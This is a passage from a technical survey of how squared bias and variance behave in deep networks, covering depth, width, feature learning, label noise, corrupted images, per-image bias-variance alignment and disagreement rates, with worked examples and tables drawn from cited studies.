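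where a larger $a$ gives more weight to the component that matters. The mean prediction is then $(a\,x_1+x_2)/(a+1)$. If the components of the test inputs are independent, with mean zero and variance 1, the averages over test points are:

| $a$ | Mean prediction | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | $0.25x_1+0.75x_2$ | 1.125 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | $0.50x_1+0.50x_2$ | 0.500 | 0.0500 |
| 3 | $0.75x_1+0.25x_2$ | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

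All three kernels fit the training point exactly. Going from $a=1$ to $a=3$ cuts squared bias by three-quarters and raises variance slightly, the same pattern as in the ResNets. Nichani and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear kernels, moving the kernel towards the target's direction never raises squared bias, and that the variance from label noise is lowest when the kernel compensates exactly for the unequal spread of the inputs. The best depth for reducing bias therefore need not be the best for reducing variance.

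Depth can change the kernel even in a linear network, if the network is convolutional. Each layer of a convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels, so it needs a rule for pixels at the edge of the image. Depth changes the kernel if the network treats everything outside the image as zero, but not if the image wraps around so that opposite edges are neighbours. In a network that averages all positions before its output, the kernel depends only on the average of the pixels when there are no convolutional layers, and treats each pixel separately at unlimited depth. At moderate depths, it groups nearby pixels, which is more useful for recognising shapes.

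To test this, Nichani and colleagues took 50 handwritten zeros and 50 ones and chose a linear target that fitted all 100 exactly. They trained on ten randomly drawn digits at a time and averaged the loss over 20 draws. The loss fell and then rose with depth, and was lowest near the depth where the kernel was best aligned with the target. They call this loss bias, but their definition holds the training inputs fixed, so the loss also includes the variance caused by the choice of digits.

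In nonlinear networks, depth changes the kernel even without convolution. In infinitely wide ReLU networks, the first few hidden layers can lower squared bias by changing the kernel. Trained networks of ordinary width can also adapt their features to the task, which gives extra layers another way to reduce squared bias.

### Balancing depth against sample size

A theory first posted in 2025 gives conditions under which the best depth grows with the number of training examples. Sonoda, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why and When Deep is Better than Shallow*, start from a fixed collection of possible hidden layers and compare networks that apply at most $k$ of them in a row. With $n$ training examples, they bound the error above that of the best possible predictor, leaving out terms that do not depend on depth, by

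$$A_k+C\,\frac{V_k}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant independent of depth. $A_k$ is the approximation error, the gap between the best network of depth at most $k$ and the best function in the target class. It can't rise with $k$, because the deeper class includes every shallower network. $V_k$ measures how many noticeably different functions the hidden layers can produce on the training inputs. More such functions mean more ways to fit the training data by chance.

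How fast $V_k$ grows depends on the layers. Sonoda and colleagues give three examples using small ReLU networks that map the interval from 0 to 1 to itself, and they treat two functions as different if they are more than 0.01 apart. In the first example, the possible layers are $x/4$ and $(x+3)/4$. Each layer shrinks earlier differences by a factor of four, so four layers shrink them to less than 0.004, and the number of distinguishable functions soon stops growing. In the second, each layer shifts $x$ by one of two amounts. The resulting function depends only on the number of shifts of each kind, so the count grows roughly as the square of the depth. In the third, the layers stretch small differences, and the count roughly doubles with every layer.

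The best depth comes from balancing the two terms. In one case, the approximation error is $(3/4)^k$ and $V_k$ grows as $\sqrt{\log k}$. In another, the approximation error is $1/k^2$ and $V_k$ grows as $\sqrt k$. Ignoring constant factors, their formulas give the following depths:

| Training examples | Depth in the first case | Depth in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 10 |
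| 10,000,000 | 28 | 25 |

In the first case, the second term grows so slowly with depth that networks deeper than the listed value have nearly the same bound. In the second case, the bound rises noticeably beyond the listed depth, so extra layers help only if there are more data. For ordinary ReLU layers with limited weights, the general bound leads to the second kind of balance, but layers that shrink differences can keep $V_k$ from growing.

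The terms that Sonoda and colleagues call bias and variance differ from the bias and variance measured in experiments. In linear regression with a noise-free linear target and half as many examples as parameters, the approximation error is zero because the model can represent the target. The measured squared bias is still 0.25 because the average fit misses part of the target. Their framework includes this error in the variance term because it comes from having too few data.

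The second term is also only an upper bound, and it can rise with depth while the measured variance falls. Sonoda and colleagues prove a lower bound under an extra assumption about the output layer, but it applies to how flexible the class of networks is, not to the error of a trained network. The proofs are machine-checked, but it remains open how closely the bounds describe real training. The proofs assume that training comes close to the lowest possible training loss at each depth, which leaves out the difficulties seen in the plain networks of 2018. The theory also keeps the width fixed and does not compare deep and wide networks with equal numbers of parameters.

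### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the ResNet measurements while varying only depth. Recent work on language models usually changes depth and width together. The closest exception is a small simulation in *Inference for Deep Neural Network Estimators in Generalized Nonparametric Models* (Meng and Li, 2025), which used fully connected networks with two to five hidden layers of 30 units. For each simulated dataset of 700 examples, Meng and Li trained many networks on random subsets of about 190 to 500 examples and averaged their predictions.

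In Meng and Li's experiments, deeper networks tended to have larger bias, the opposite of the trend in the ResNets. Their figures are not directly comparable with squared bias, because they measure bias as the average signed error, in which errors in opposite directions cancel. Their networks were also narrow and trained on little data, so training difficulties are a plausible cause of the larger bias. That would be compatible with the theory of Sonoda and colleagues, in which the best available network can't get worse with depth, although the trained network can.

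Their results for networks with two hidden layers also allow a rough comparison of bias and variance. With yes-or-no outcomes and the smallest subsets, the mean squared error of the estimated log-odds was about 0.47, of which at least 0.35 was variance. Variance therefore dominated, even though each prediction was an average over many networks. Averaging had removed much of the variance due to starting weights, so most of what remained probably came from the choice of the 700 examples.

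## How do training-set size, feature learning and shifted test data change the balance?

A larger training set usually lowers squared bias and sampling variance, but networks with different starting weights may still disagree. With enough data, initialisation variance can therefore make up most of the remaining error. Image classifiers seem to need far more data to reach this point than networks that learn simple functions, and networks that learn features need more data than lazy ones. Corrupting the test images shifts the balance towards bias, because it adds more squared bias than variance.

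### Why finite width puts a floor under the error

Infinitely wide lazy networks all predict with the same tangent kernel. At a finite width $N$, the kernel depends on the starting weights and differs between networks by an amount of order $1/\sqrt N$. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, expand the prediction around its infinite-width value $f_\infty$:

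$$f(x)=f_\infty(x)+\frac{r(x)}{\sqrt N}+\text{terms of order }\frac1N .$$

The random function $r$ depends on the starting weights and averages to zero over them, so the variance from initialisation is about $\mathbb{E}[r^2]/N$. Averaging the outputs of many networks removes the $r$ term and leaves nearly the error of an infinitely wide network.

With $P$ training examples, the expected error of a single network is approximately

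$$E_\infty(P)+\frac{C}{N},$$

where $E_\infty$ is the infinite-width error and $C$ measures the spread caused by the starting weights. More data lower the first term. They may not lower the second, because a lazy network can only combine the features it started with, and extra examples can't supply the missing ones. In the linear network with a random first layer, for example, initialisation variance remains even with unlimited data.

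In the tasks Atanasov and colleagues studied, $E_\infty$ falls as $1/P^2$ for large training sets, so it equals $C/N$ when $P$ is proportional to $\sqrt N$. The invented figures below use $E_\infty=(100/P)^2$ and an initialisation variance of $10/N$.

| Training examples | Infinite-width error | Share of error from initialisation variance, width 1,000 | Share, width 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0400 | 20% | 6% |
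| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 50% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 0.0025 | 80% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 0.0006 | 94% | 80% |

Making the network four times as wide only doubles the number of examples at which initialisation variance reaches half of the error.

The variance of test error between image classifiers follows a similar pattern. In *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020) modelled this variance as a constant due to initialisation and optimisation, plus a term due to the choice of training sample, which falls as $1/n$ for $n$ training examples. They checked the model against many networks trained on CIFAR-100. It supports the argument only indirectly, because it describes the variance of error rates rather than of predictions at a test point.

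### The polynomial experiment

Atanasov and colleagues tested the argument on a task with no label noise. The inputs were random points on a sphere in ten dimensions, and the target was a polynomial of degree one to four that varied along only one direction. Most of the networks had two hidden layers of ReLU units. Their widths ranged from 30 to about 2,150, and the training sets had between 30 and 10,000 examples.

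For each combination of settings, they drew 20 training sets and 20 sets of starting weights and trained a network on every pairing, which gave 400 networks. They used full-batch gradient descent until the training loss reached one millionth, and discarded runs that failed to train well enough. They subtracted each network's starting output from its predictions so that its predictions began at zero. Without this step, a lazy network keeps some variance from its starting output even at infinite width.

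To isolate initialisation variance, they averaged the predictions of the 20 networks that shared a training set. They call the error of this average the bias, but it contains sampling variance as well as squared bias. They defined the onset of variance-limited behaviour as the training-set size at which averaging removes half of the error. An average of 20 networks still contains a twentieth of the initialisation variance, so initialisation variance makes up about 53% of the error before averaging at this size. Total variance, which also includes sampling variance, must therefore exceed squared bias.

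Lazy networks of width 1,000 always had a higher error than the infinitely wide network. The gap widened with more data, because the infinite-width error kept falling while the error of the finite networks levelled off. Averaging the predictions of networks trained from different starting weights removed much of the gap, and the fraction of error removed grew with the training set. The training-set size at which the error began to level off grew roughly as $\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the width, as the argument predicts.

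Averaging the grid of networks the other way, over training sets with the starting weights fixed, did not lower the error substantially. This average removes both the sampling variance and the variance from the interaction between weights and data, so most of the variance in these networks must have come from the starting weights alone. In the random-features model, by contrast, the interaction dominates the variance near the interpolation threshold.

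### Lazy and rich training

Atanasov and colleagues controlled feature learning through the scale $\alpha$ of the network's output. When $\alpha$ is large, small changes to the weights are enough to fit the targets, so training is lazy. Training becomes rich as $\alpha$ decreases, because the weights have to change much more. The change in the features is proportional to $1/(\alpha\sqrt N)$.

With $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 20, richer networks had lower error both before and after the onset, and the onset came at a larger training-set size. At any training-set size, averaging removed a smaller share of their error. At intermediate sizes, they outperformed the infinitely wide lazy network. But with enough data their error levelled off too, and the infinitely wide network had lower error.

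Rich training changes both terms because it changes the kernel. Atanasov and colleagues measured how well the final kernel matched the target using

$$\frac{y^\top K y}{\lVert y\rVert^2\operatorname{Tr}K},$$

where $y$ holds the targets at the test points and $K$ holds the kernel's values between them. The measure is 1 when the kernel is proportional to $yy^\top$, and $1/n$ when it treats $n$ test points as unrelated. It rose with richer training and with more data. Kernel regression with the final kernel reproduced the networks' test error closely, which supports the view that the better match accounts for much of the improvement.

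The way the kernel changes during training probably also explains the lower variance. When the starting weights are small, the kernel first grows in the direction of the training targets, and later changes mainly in size. Networks with different starting weights therefore end with more similar kernels. A model with random features reproduced the $\sqrt N$ onset and some of the benefit of a better-matched kernel, but not the slopes of all the error curves.

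The size of this benefit depends on the task. Atanasov and colleagues expected feature learning to help on their task because only one input direction mattered, and it helped more when they added irrelevant dimensions. They cite earlier work in which lazy networks did better on some other tasks. The $\sqrt N$ result also combines the effects of width and laziness, because widening a network at a fixed $\alpha$ makes its training lazier. Quadrupling the width halves the change in the network's features.

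### Why the onset can be later for images

The onset depends on how quickly the infinite-width error falls. If that error is proportional to $P^{-\beta}$ and initialisation variance to $1/N$, the onset is proportional to $N^{1/\beta}$. The polynomial tasks have $\beta=2$, but Atanasov and colleagues expect a smaller $\beta$ for realistic tasks. A tenfold increase in width then delays the onset much more:

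| $\beta$ | Increase in onset for ten times the width |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times |

They also trained wide residual networks to separate CIFAR-10 animals from vehicles, using 512 to 32,768 images. For each size, they drew five training sets and trained 20 networks on each, changing the starting weights and the order of examples every time. Rich networks again had the lowest error, and very lazy networks became variance-limited earliest. But the variance of the rich networks eventually began to fall with more data. It is therefore reasonable to describe lazy networks as having a floor that more data can't lower, but this doesn't necessarily apply to networks that keep improving their features.

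### Output sensitivity and the conflict with image experiments

Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, concluded that variance becomes the larger part of test loss as image classifiers get more data. This appears to contradict Yang and colleagues, who found that squared bias was larger in networks trained on 25,000 images. But Yang and colleagues measured both terms, while Forouzesh and colleagues inferred which was larger from a different quantity.

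That quantity is output sensitivity. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each input and recorded how much the logits changed. Sensitivity $S$ is the variance of this change, after averaging the change over the outputs. For a classifier with $K$ classes and no added constants, they derived

$$\text{variance}\approx\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)S\,\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2},$$

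where $\sigma_x^2$ is the mean square of an input component and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the added noise. Most of their networks trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with cross-entropy loss, and they averaged the results over ten runs. Across several convolutional architectures, the logarithms of sensitivity and test loss had a correlation of 0.97. In another comparison, of VGG and ResNet classifiers, the correlation between sensitivity and loss was 0.65.

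Forouzesh and colleagues related variance to test loss by neglecting squared bias, because the training loss was close to zero. The relation fitted poorly for ResNets trained on only 1,000 images and better for those trained on more. The researchers took this improvement as a sign that variance had become dominant.

The improved fit is weak evidence for that conclusion. A network can fit its training data exactly and still have a large squared bias on new data, as happens in over-parameterised linear regression. Sensitivity could also predict test loss well if squared bias and variance rose and fell together.

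A second problem with the derivation is that it treats the trained weights as independent random numbers with mean zero, which makes the average logits zero. To the same approximation, the mean prediction for ten classes would be 0.1 for every class. Its squared bias against a one-hot label would be $0.9^2+9\times0.1^2=0.90$, which is far from negligible. The correlation with test loss may still make sensitivity useful for comparing architectures, but it doesn't show whether bias or variance is larger. Forouzesh and colleagues plotted bias and variance directly only for a regression task, predicting house prices in Boston.

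| Study | Training data | Loss | Draws that count towards variance | Larger term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atanasov and colleagues | Up to 10,000 noise-free polynomial examples | Squared error | Starting weights | Initialisation variance, with enough data |
| Forouzesh and colleagues | Mostly 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | Cross-entropy | Starting weights and optimiser | Variance with more data, by inference |
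| Yang and colleagues | 25,000 CIFAR-10 images | Squared error | Starting weights and training set | Squared bias |

The different definitions of variance can't explain the disagreement, because Yang and colleagues also counted sampling variance, which should have made their variance larger, not smaller. They used observed labels, which adds label noise to squared bias, but the task and the loss are more likely to matter. The polynomial is simple enough for the squared bias to become tiny with a few thousand examples. Images are much harder, so a classifier trained on 25,000 of them can still have a large squared bias.

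Whether bias or variance is larger can depend on the loss, even for the same predictions, so a result for cross-entropy may not hold for squared error. Suppose two equally likely networks classify an example with two possible classes. One gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01. Under squared error, squared bias is 0.50 and variance is 0.48. Under cross-entropy, bias is 0.69 and variance is 1.61, because the second network's confident mistake produces a very large loss.

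### Ensembles and larger networks

The floor from limited width also affects whether extra parameters reduce test error more in an ensemble or in one larger network. When hidden layers connect to each other, the number of parameters grows roughly as $N^2$, so four networks of width $N$ have about as many as one of width $2N$. If the networks are lazy and variance-limited, averaging the four divides initialisation variance by four, while doubling the width only halves it. If most of the error is squared bias, averaging removes little of the error, and a larger network may do better by lowering the bias.

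Hoiem and colleagues compared several smaller networks with one larger network on CIFAR-100, using networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With 400 training images per class, six ResNet18s with 70 million parameters in total had a higher error than one ResNet101 with 45 million. Three ResNet50s also did worse than a single wide ResNet50 of similar total size, but they did better than it when the training set was small.

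That advantage on small training sets does not contradict the polynomial experiment. Copies of the same pretrained network differ at the start only in their new last layer, so their starting weights vary much less. Even with random starting weights, most of the language-model ensembles that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested did worse than single models of the same total size.

Atanasov and colleagues also averaged the final kernels of several networks and then ran one kernel regression with the averaged kernel. For lazy networks of width 100 learning a linear target, this gave a much lower error than averaging the networks' predictions, because it reduces the random errors in the kernel before they affect the fit. For rich networks, the two methods performed about equally well.

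### Noise that reaches the test predictions

The polynomial experiment had no label noise, which is another source of variance. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, follow the effect of noisy training labels in networks whose kernel changes during training. They write the error of one trained network at a test point as the sum of three parts:

$$f(x)-t=\underbrace{b}_{\text{"bias"}}+\underbrace{v_{\text{res}}}_{\text{noise in the reservoir}}+\underbrace{v_{\text{sig}}}_{\text{noise in the signal channel}} .$$

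The signal channel consists of the combinations of training outputs along which training reduced the loss, and the reservoir consists of those that training could not change. Test predictions change only when the parameters do, so noise in the reservoir never affects the predictions and $v_{\text{res}}$ is exactly zero.

For example, suppose a model has one adjustable parameter and two training examples with the same input. The true target is 1.0, but the noisy labels are 1.3 and 0.9. The model must give both examples the same output, so training settles on the average label, 1.1. The average noise, 0.1, is in the signal channel and affects the test prediction. The rest of the noise, 0.2 for the first label and −0.2 for the second, is in the reservoir and remains as training error.

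This example also shows that the reservoir protects a network only from noise that the network hasn't fitted. Noise in the reservoir always remains as training error, so a network that fits every noisy label exactly has none of its noise there.

The exact split assumes squared error, continuous gradient descent, and outputs that vary smoothly with the parameters. It does not require infinite width or a nearly constant kernel. In one experiment, the kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its original size. Litman and Guo predicted changes in test outputs from changes in training outputs, with a correlation of 0.991 and a relative error of about 17%.

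Their first term describes a single training run, so it differs from the squared bias of the usual decomposition. It includes error from that network's starting output and training inputs, which would count as variance in an average over all the draws. When features change, the noisy labels also affect the path of training, so this term can depend on the noise too. The split shows how noise can affect a test prediction, but not whether squared bias or variance is larger.

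Noise in the signal channel can still have a small effect if training uses random batches of examples. Litman and Guo show that a real pattern in the data can move test predictions by an amount proportional to the training time $T$. For noise, they bound the movement by a quantity of order

$$\frac{T}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\eta T}{b}},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $b$ the batch size. A training set 100 times as large reduces the first part tenfold but leaves the second unchanged. The bound assumes limited gradient noise, and that replacing a couple of training examples changes the relevant gradients only by an amount of order $1/n$.

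They used the theory to design an optimiser that holds back updates to a parameter when its gradients differ too much within a batch. On a preference-learning task for a small language model, with 30% of the training preferences reversed, the optimiser raised accuracy from 0.566 to 0.641. This is encouraging for noisy data, but the experiment did not measure variance between runs.

### Corrupted test images

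All the results above use test points from the same source as the training data. Yang and colleagues also tested their ResNet34 classifiers on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and weather effects. They had trained the networks only on the original images.

Squared bias and variance were both higher on the corrupted images. Squared bias remained the larger term and accounted for most of the added error. Deeper networks again had lower squared bias and higher variance. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest that extra depth may help with corrupted images, consistent with earlier experiments they cite.

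Networks that have never trained on blurred images can all misclassify them in the same way. Suppose two equally likely networks assign the probabilities below to the correct class out of two.

| Image | Network A | Network B | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Blurred | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 1.06 |

Blurring quadruples the variance, but this increase accounts for only 6% of the added error. An ensemble could reduce the error on the blurred image by at most 0.08.

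Some of the measured increase in squared bias may be label noise. If blur hides the difference between a cat and a dog, no predictor can reliably tell from the image which it is. Yang and colleagues compared predictions with the observed labels, so their measure of squared bias includes this error. Their experiment shows that most of the added error is common to all the networks, but not how much of it better training could remove.

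## How are bias and variance related across individual test points?

In large image classifiers, squared bias and variance rise and fall together across test images. They are roughly equal at images that the networks classify correctly, while squared bias is larger at images they misclassify. Theory explains why the two terms can be equal on average over many test points, and why the rate at which two networks disagree is often close to their error rate. It does not yet explain why the two terms are nearly equal at single images.

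### Measurements at single images

Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023), in *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*, estimated bias and variance for each test image. They trained classifiers with cross-entropy loss but split the squared error of the output probabilities into these terms, using the observed label as the target. Each network had its own starting weights and bootstrap training set.

| Architecture | Data | Networks trained |
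|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20 |
| EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNet-V2 | ImageNet | 10 each |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 100 for each dataset |
| ResNets of eight sizes | CIFAR-10 | 50 of each size |

On logarithmic scales, the correctly classified images lay close to the line where squared bias equals variance. To measure how closely, Chen and colleagues fitted

$$\log(\text{variance})=a+b\,\log(\text{squared bias}).$$

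| Data | Architecture | Slope $b$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.897 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 0.901 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 0.964 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-8 | 0.882 | 0.979 |

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in log variance that the line accounts for. A slope of 1 would mean that variance is proportional to squared bias.

The paper's main equation uses squared bias, but the caption of its regression table refers to bias. Which one the regression used doesn't affect $R^2$, because the logarithm of squared bias is twice the logarithm of bias, but it changes the meaning of the slope. If the regression had used bias, a slope of 0.9 would mean that a 100-fold fall in squared bias reduces variance only eightfold, which would contradict the plots. The regression almost certainly used squared bias, in which case a 100-fold fall in squared bias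 reduces variance about 63-fold, which is close to proportional.

Even when $R^2$ is high on logarithmic scales, individual points can have large relative differences from the fitted line. For example, if the base-10 logarithm of variance has a standard deviation of 1.5, an $R^2$ of 0.977 means that a typical point differs from the line by a factor of about 1.7. On ordinary scales, the points therefore form a cone that widens as squared bias grows.

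*On Bias-Variance Alignment in Deep Models* (2024), the conference version, adds a test of whether the regression's errors are correlated with log bias. The test finds no correlation, with all p-values above 0.99. However, least-squares regression always makes its errors uncorrelated with the variable it uses for prediction, so this result is not evidence for a straight line.

The conference version adds a text task, in which 20 copies of the language model BERT learned to sort questions into 47 types. Bias and variance were again aligned, for both two-layer and eight-layer versions of BERT. All copies started from the same pretrained weights, so this alignment does not require completely new starting weights for each copy.

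### Where the alignment fails

The eight sizes of ResNet had between 8 and 110 layers, and the smallest had a single filter in its first group of layers instead of the usual 16. Bias and variance were not aligned in the smallest network, but they became more clearly aligned as size increased. Leaving out the bootstrap, so that only the starting weights and the order of examples varied, made little difference.

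Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is a property of over-parameterised networks. Their experiment supports a link between alignment and network size, but larger networks are also more accurate and more confident, and either difference could be the cause.

The alignment also disappeared when they split the cross-entropy of the ImageNet networks instead of the squared error. They prove that, for cross-entropy, the ratio of bias to variance can take any positive value even if the average probabilities are correct. In their example, both classes are equally likely, and half the networks give the first class a probability of $\epsilon$ while the rest give it $1-\epsilon$. The bias is 0.69 for every $\epsilon$, but the variance is 0.02 when $\epsilon=0.4$ and grows without limit as $\epsilon$ approaches zero.

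### What equality means with two classes

Suppose that a network gives the wrong class a probability $q$, which varies from one network to the next. Its prediction is $(1-q,q)$ and the label is $(1,0)$, so

$$\text{squared bias}=2(\mathbb{E}q)^2,\qquad \text{variance}=2\operatorname{Var}(q).$$

Squared bias and variance are equal only when the standard deviation of $q$ across networks equals its mean. If half the networks give $q=0$ and half give $q=0.04$, both terms are 0.0008. If half give 0.01 and half give 0.03, squared bias is still 0.0008 but variance is only 0.0002, so good accuracy alone does not make them equal.

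One simple way to get alignment is for the log-odds, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, to vary by about the same amount at every test point. Suppose that they are normally distributed across networks, with a centre that differs between test points but the same standard deviation $\tau$. When $q$ is small,

$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{squared bias}}\approx e^{\tau^2}-1 .$$

Variance is then proportional to squared bias, however much the centre moves. The two terms are equal when $\tau=0.83$, meaning $q$ typically differs between networks by a factor of about 2.3. This calculation only works when $q$ is small. The smallest networks are less confident, which may be why they show no alignment. The calculation doesn't explain why $\tau$ should be close to 0.83.

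The larger squared bias at misclassified points follows partly from arithmetic. Since $q$, the predicted probability of the wrong class, lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most $\mathbb{E}q\,(1-\mathbb{E}q)$. If the mean prediction favours the wrong class, then $\mathbb{E}q>\tfrac12$ and this limit is below $(\mathbb{E}q)^2$. With two classes, squared bias therefore exceeds variance at every point that the mean prediction misclassifies.

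With more classes, there can be exceptions. For example, if 40% of networks vote for the correct class, 41% vote for one wrong class, and the rest spread their votes over many others, squared bias is about 0.53 and variance is about 0.67.

Chen and colleagues suggest that deep networks generalise well because squared bias limits their variance. But with two classes, squared bias limits the variance of any classifier at the points it misclassifies, even if the classifier is bad. This limit also doesn't keep the total error low, because squared bias can be large.

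### Hard votes and random labels

Now suppose that each network puts all its probability on one class, and that a fraction $p$ of the networks choose the correct one. With two classes,

$$\text{squared bias}=2(1-p)^2,\qquad \text{variance}=2p(1-p),\qquad \frac{\text{squared bias}}{\text{variance}}=\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

If 90% of the networks are right, squared bias is 0.02 and variance is 0.18. At any point that most but not all networks classify correctly, variance is the larger term. The two are equal only when the networks are evenly split or when both terms are zero.

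Squared bias and variance can differ at every image and still be equal on average, if the labels occur in the same proportions as the networks' votes. Suppose 90% of the networks vote "cat" and 10% vote "dog" on each of ten images, of which nine are cats and one is a dog. Variance is 0.18 for every image. Squared bias is 0.02 for each cat and 1.62 for the dog, which also averages to 0.18.

### What calibration implies

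An ensemble is calibrated if the probabilities in its mean prediction match observed frequencies. For example, of the images it gives a 90% chance of being a cat, 90% are cats.

To relate calibration to the two terms, let $m_k$ be the mean predicted probability of class $k$ at an input, and let $p_k$ be its true probability there. Chen and colleagues average squared bias over the possible labels and subtract the variance:

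$$\mathbb{E}_y[\text{squared bias}]-\text{variance}=U+2\sum_k m_k(m_k-p_k),\qquad U=1-\mathbb{E}\sum_k f_k^2 .$$

Here $f_k$ is one network's probability for class $k$. The term $U$ measures how much individual networks spread their probability across classes, and is zero when each network puts all its probability on one class.

The formula follows from expanding the squares. Averaged over labels, squared bias is $1-2\sum_k m_kp_k+\sum_k m_k^2$. Variance is $\mathbb{E}\sum_k f_k^2-\sum_k m_k^2$, and subtracting it from squared bias gives the right-hand side.

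If the ensemble is calibrated, the sum involving $m_k-p_k$ averages to zero over the test distribution. Average squared bias then equals average variance plus average $U$, so variance can't be larger than squared bias on average, and the two are equal if every network is fully confident. If calibration is imperfect, average squared bias minus average variance differs from average $U$ by at most twice the class-wise calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency, summed over all classes.

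The theorem does not explain why bias and variance are nearly equal at single images, because calibration normally describes groups of inputs. Chen and colleagues also consider a stricter form of calibration, in which $m_k=p_k$ at every input. But under this condition, if an image's class is certain, every network must give that class a probability of 1, so bias and variance are both zero.

The problem also remains when confidence is high. A small $U$ makes the average terms close in absolute size, but the regression concerns their ratio. Suppose the mean and standard deviation of $q$ are both 0.001. Squared bias and variance are then both 0.000002, but $U$ is about 0.002. That is a thousand times larger, so an approximation with an error of that size can't show that squared bias and variance are nearly equal.

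### The check of the calibration theorem

Chen and colleagues checked the bound on four narrowed versions of ResNet-8 trained on CIFAR-10. They sorted predicted probabilities into 20 equal ranges to measure calibration.

| Width relative to standard ResNet-8 | Calibration error | Departure from average $U$ | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 1/4 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
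| 1/8 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 1/16 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

The departure is below the bound in every row, as the theorem requires. But it would be zero with perfect calibration, and here it is at least 0.63 on a scale where squared error can't exceed 2. Calibration therefore explains little about these networks, which also show the weakest alignment. A better test would measure calibration in the large networks that do show alignment and check whether it predicts the ratio between the terms.

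### The neural-collapse model

The second explanation starts from neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in classifier training. The last-layer features of all training images in a class become nearly identical, and the classes end up equally far apart. Chen and colleagues assume that a test image has the features of its class plus random noise that differs between networks. Neural collapse doesn't determine the distribution of this noise, so they chose a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that makes the calculation manageable.

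With two classes, their assumption gives

$$q=\frac{F}{e^{2s}+F},$$

where $s$ is the strength of the class signal and $F$ is the ratio of two independent random numbers, each exponentially distributed with mean 1. Their formulas then give:

| Signal strength $s$ | Mean of $q$ | Squared bias | Variance | Squared bias / variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 1.6 |
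| 1 | 0.21 | 0.084 | 0.100 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.057 | 0.0066 | 0.026 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.0004 | 0.0000003 | 0.00009 | 0.004 |

In the model, squared bias and variance both fall as the signal gets stronger, but they are equal only near $s=0.86$. At $s=5$, variance is about 270 times squared bias. Between $s=1$ and $s=5$, the slope on logarithmic scales is about 0.56, well below the measured slopes of 0.88 to 0.96.

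Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the noise assumption is a simplification. The model gives the logits for correct and incorrect classes the same variance, but in real networks their variances often differ clearly.

They also simulated the model with 200 test points and ten networks, and reported clear alignment for $s=5$, 10, 20 and 100. However, all the points in each simulation had the same $s$, so they had the same true squared bias and the same true variance. The differences between points came entirely from estimating these two quantities with only ten networks.

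Such estimates can fall on a straight line by chance. If one of ten networks gives $q=M$ and the others give almost zero, the plain estimate of squared bias is $2(M/10)^2$ and the variance estimate is $2M^2/10$. Their ratio is 1/10 for every $M$, so points with different $M$ form a straight line with slope 1 on log-log axes.

This effect probably doesn't account for the measurements on real images. One unusual network among 20 would make the estimated variance 20 times the squared bias, but the two were roughly equal for the real images. The effect could still make the band around the line look narrower than it should.

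### Disagreement between two training runs

The average equality of squared bias and variance can be used to estimate test error without labels. Two networks that each misclassify 10% of images could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of the images. Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal found in 2020 that the disagreement rate was close to the error rate when the networks had separate training sets. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021) that this remained roughly true when the networks shared a training set and differed only in their starting weights or the order of the examples.

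Chen and colleagues show how this relates to the two terms. Treat each network's answer as a hard vote. The squared distance between two votes is 0 if they agree and 2 if they disagree, and its average is twice the variance. The disagreement rate therefore equals the variance. In the same way, a vote's squared distance from the label is 2 when it is wrong, so the error rate is half the sum of squared bias and variance. Subtracting gives

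$$\text{disagreement rate}-\text{error rate}=\frac{\text{variance}-\text{squared bias}}{2}.$$

The two rates are equal exactly when average squared bias equals average variance, so both terms can be calculated from the rates that Jiang and colleagues report. Each of their CIFAR experiments used 100 ResNet18s trained on 10,000 images.

| Data and what varied | Error rate | Disagreement rate = variance | Squared bias |
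|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training set and weights | 0.336 | 0.348 | 0.324 |
| CIFAR-10, weights only | 0.337 | 0.307 | 0.367 |
| CIFAR-100, training set and weights | 0.679 | 0.695 | 0.663 |
| CIFAR-100, weights only | 0.681 | 0.595 | 0.768 |

Variance is slightly larger than squared bias when each network is trained on a new training set. If all the networks share the same training set, the variance from sampling the training data counts as squared bias instead, so the disagreement rate falls below the error rate.

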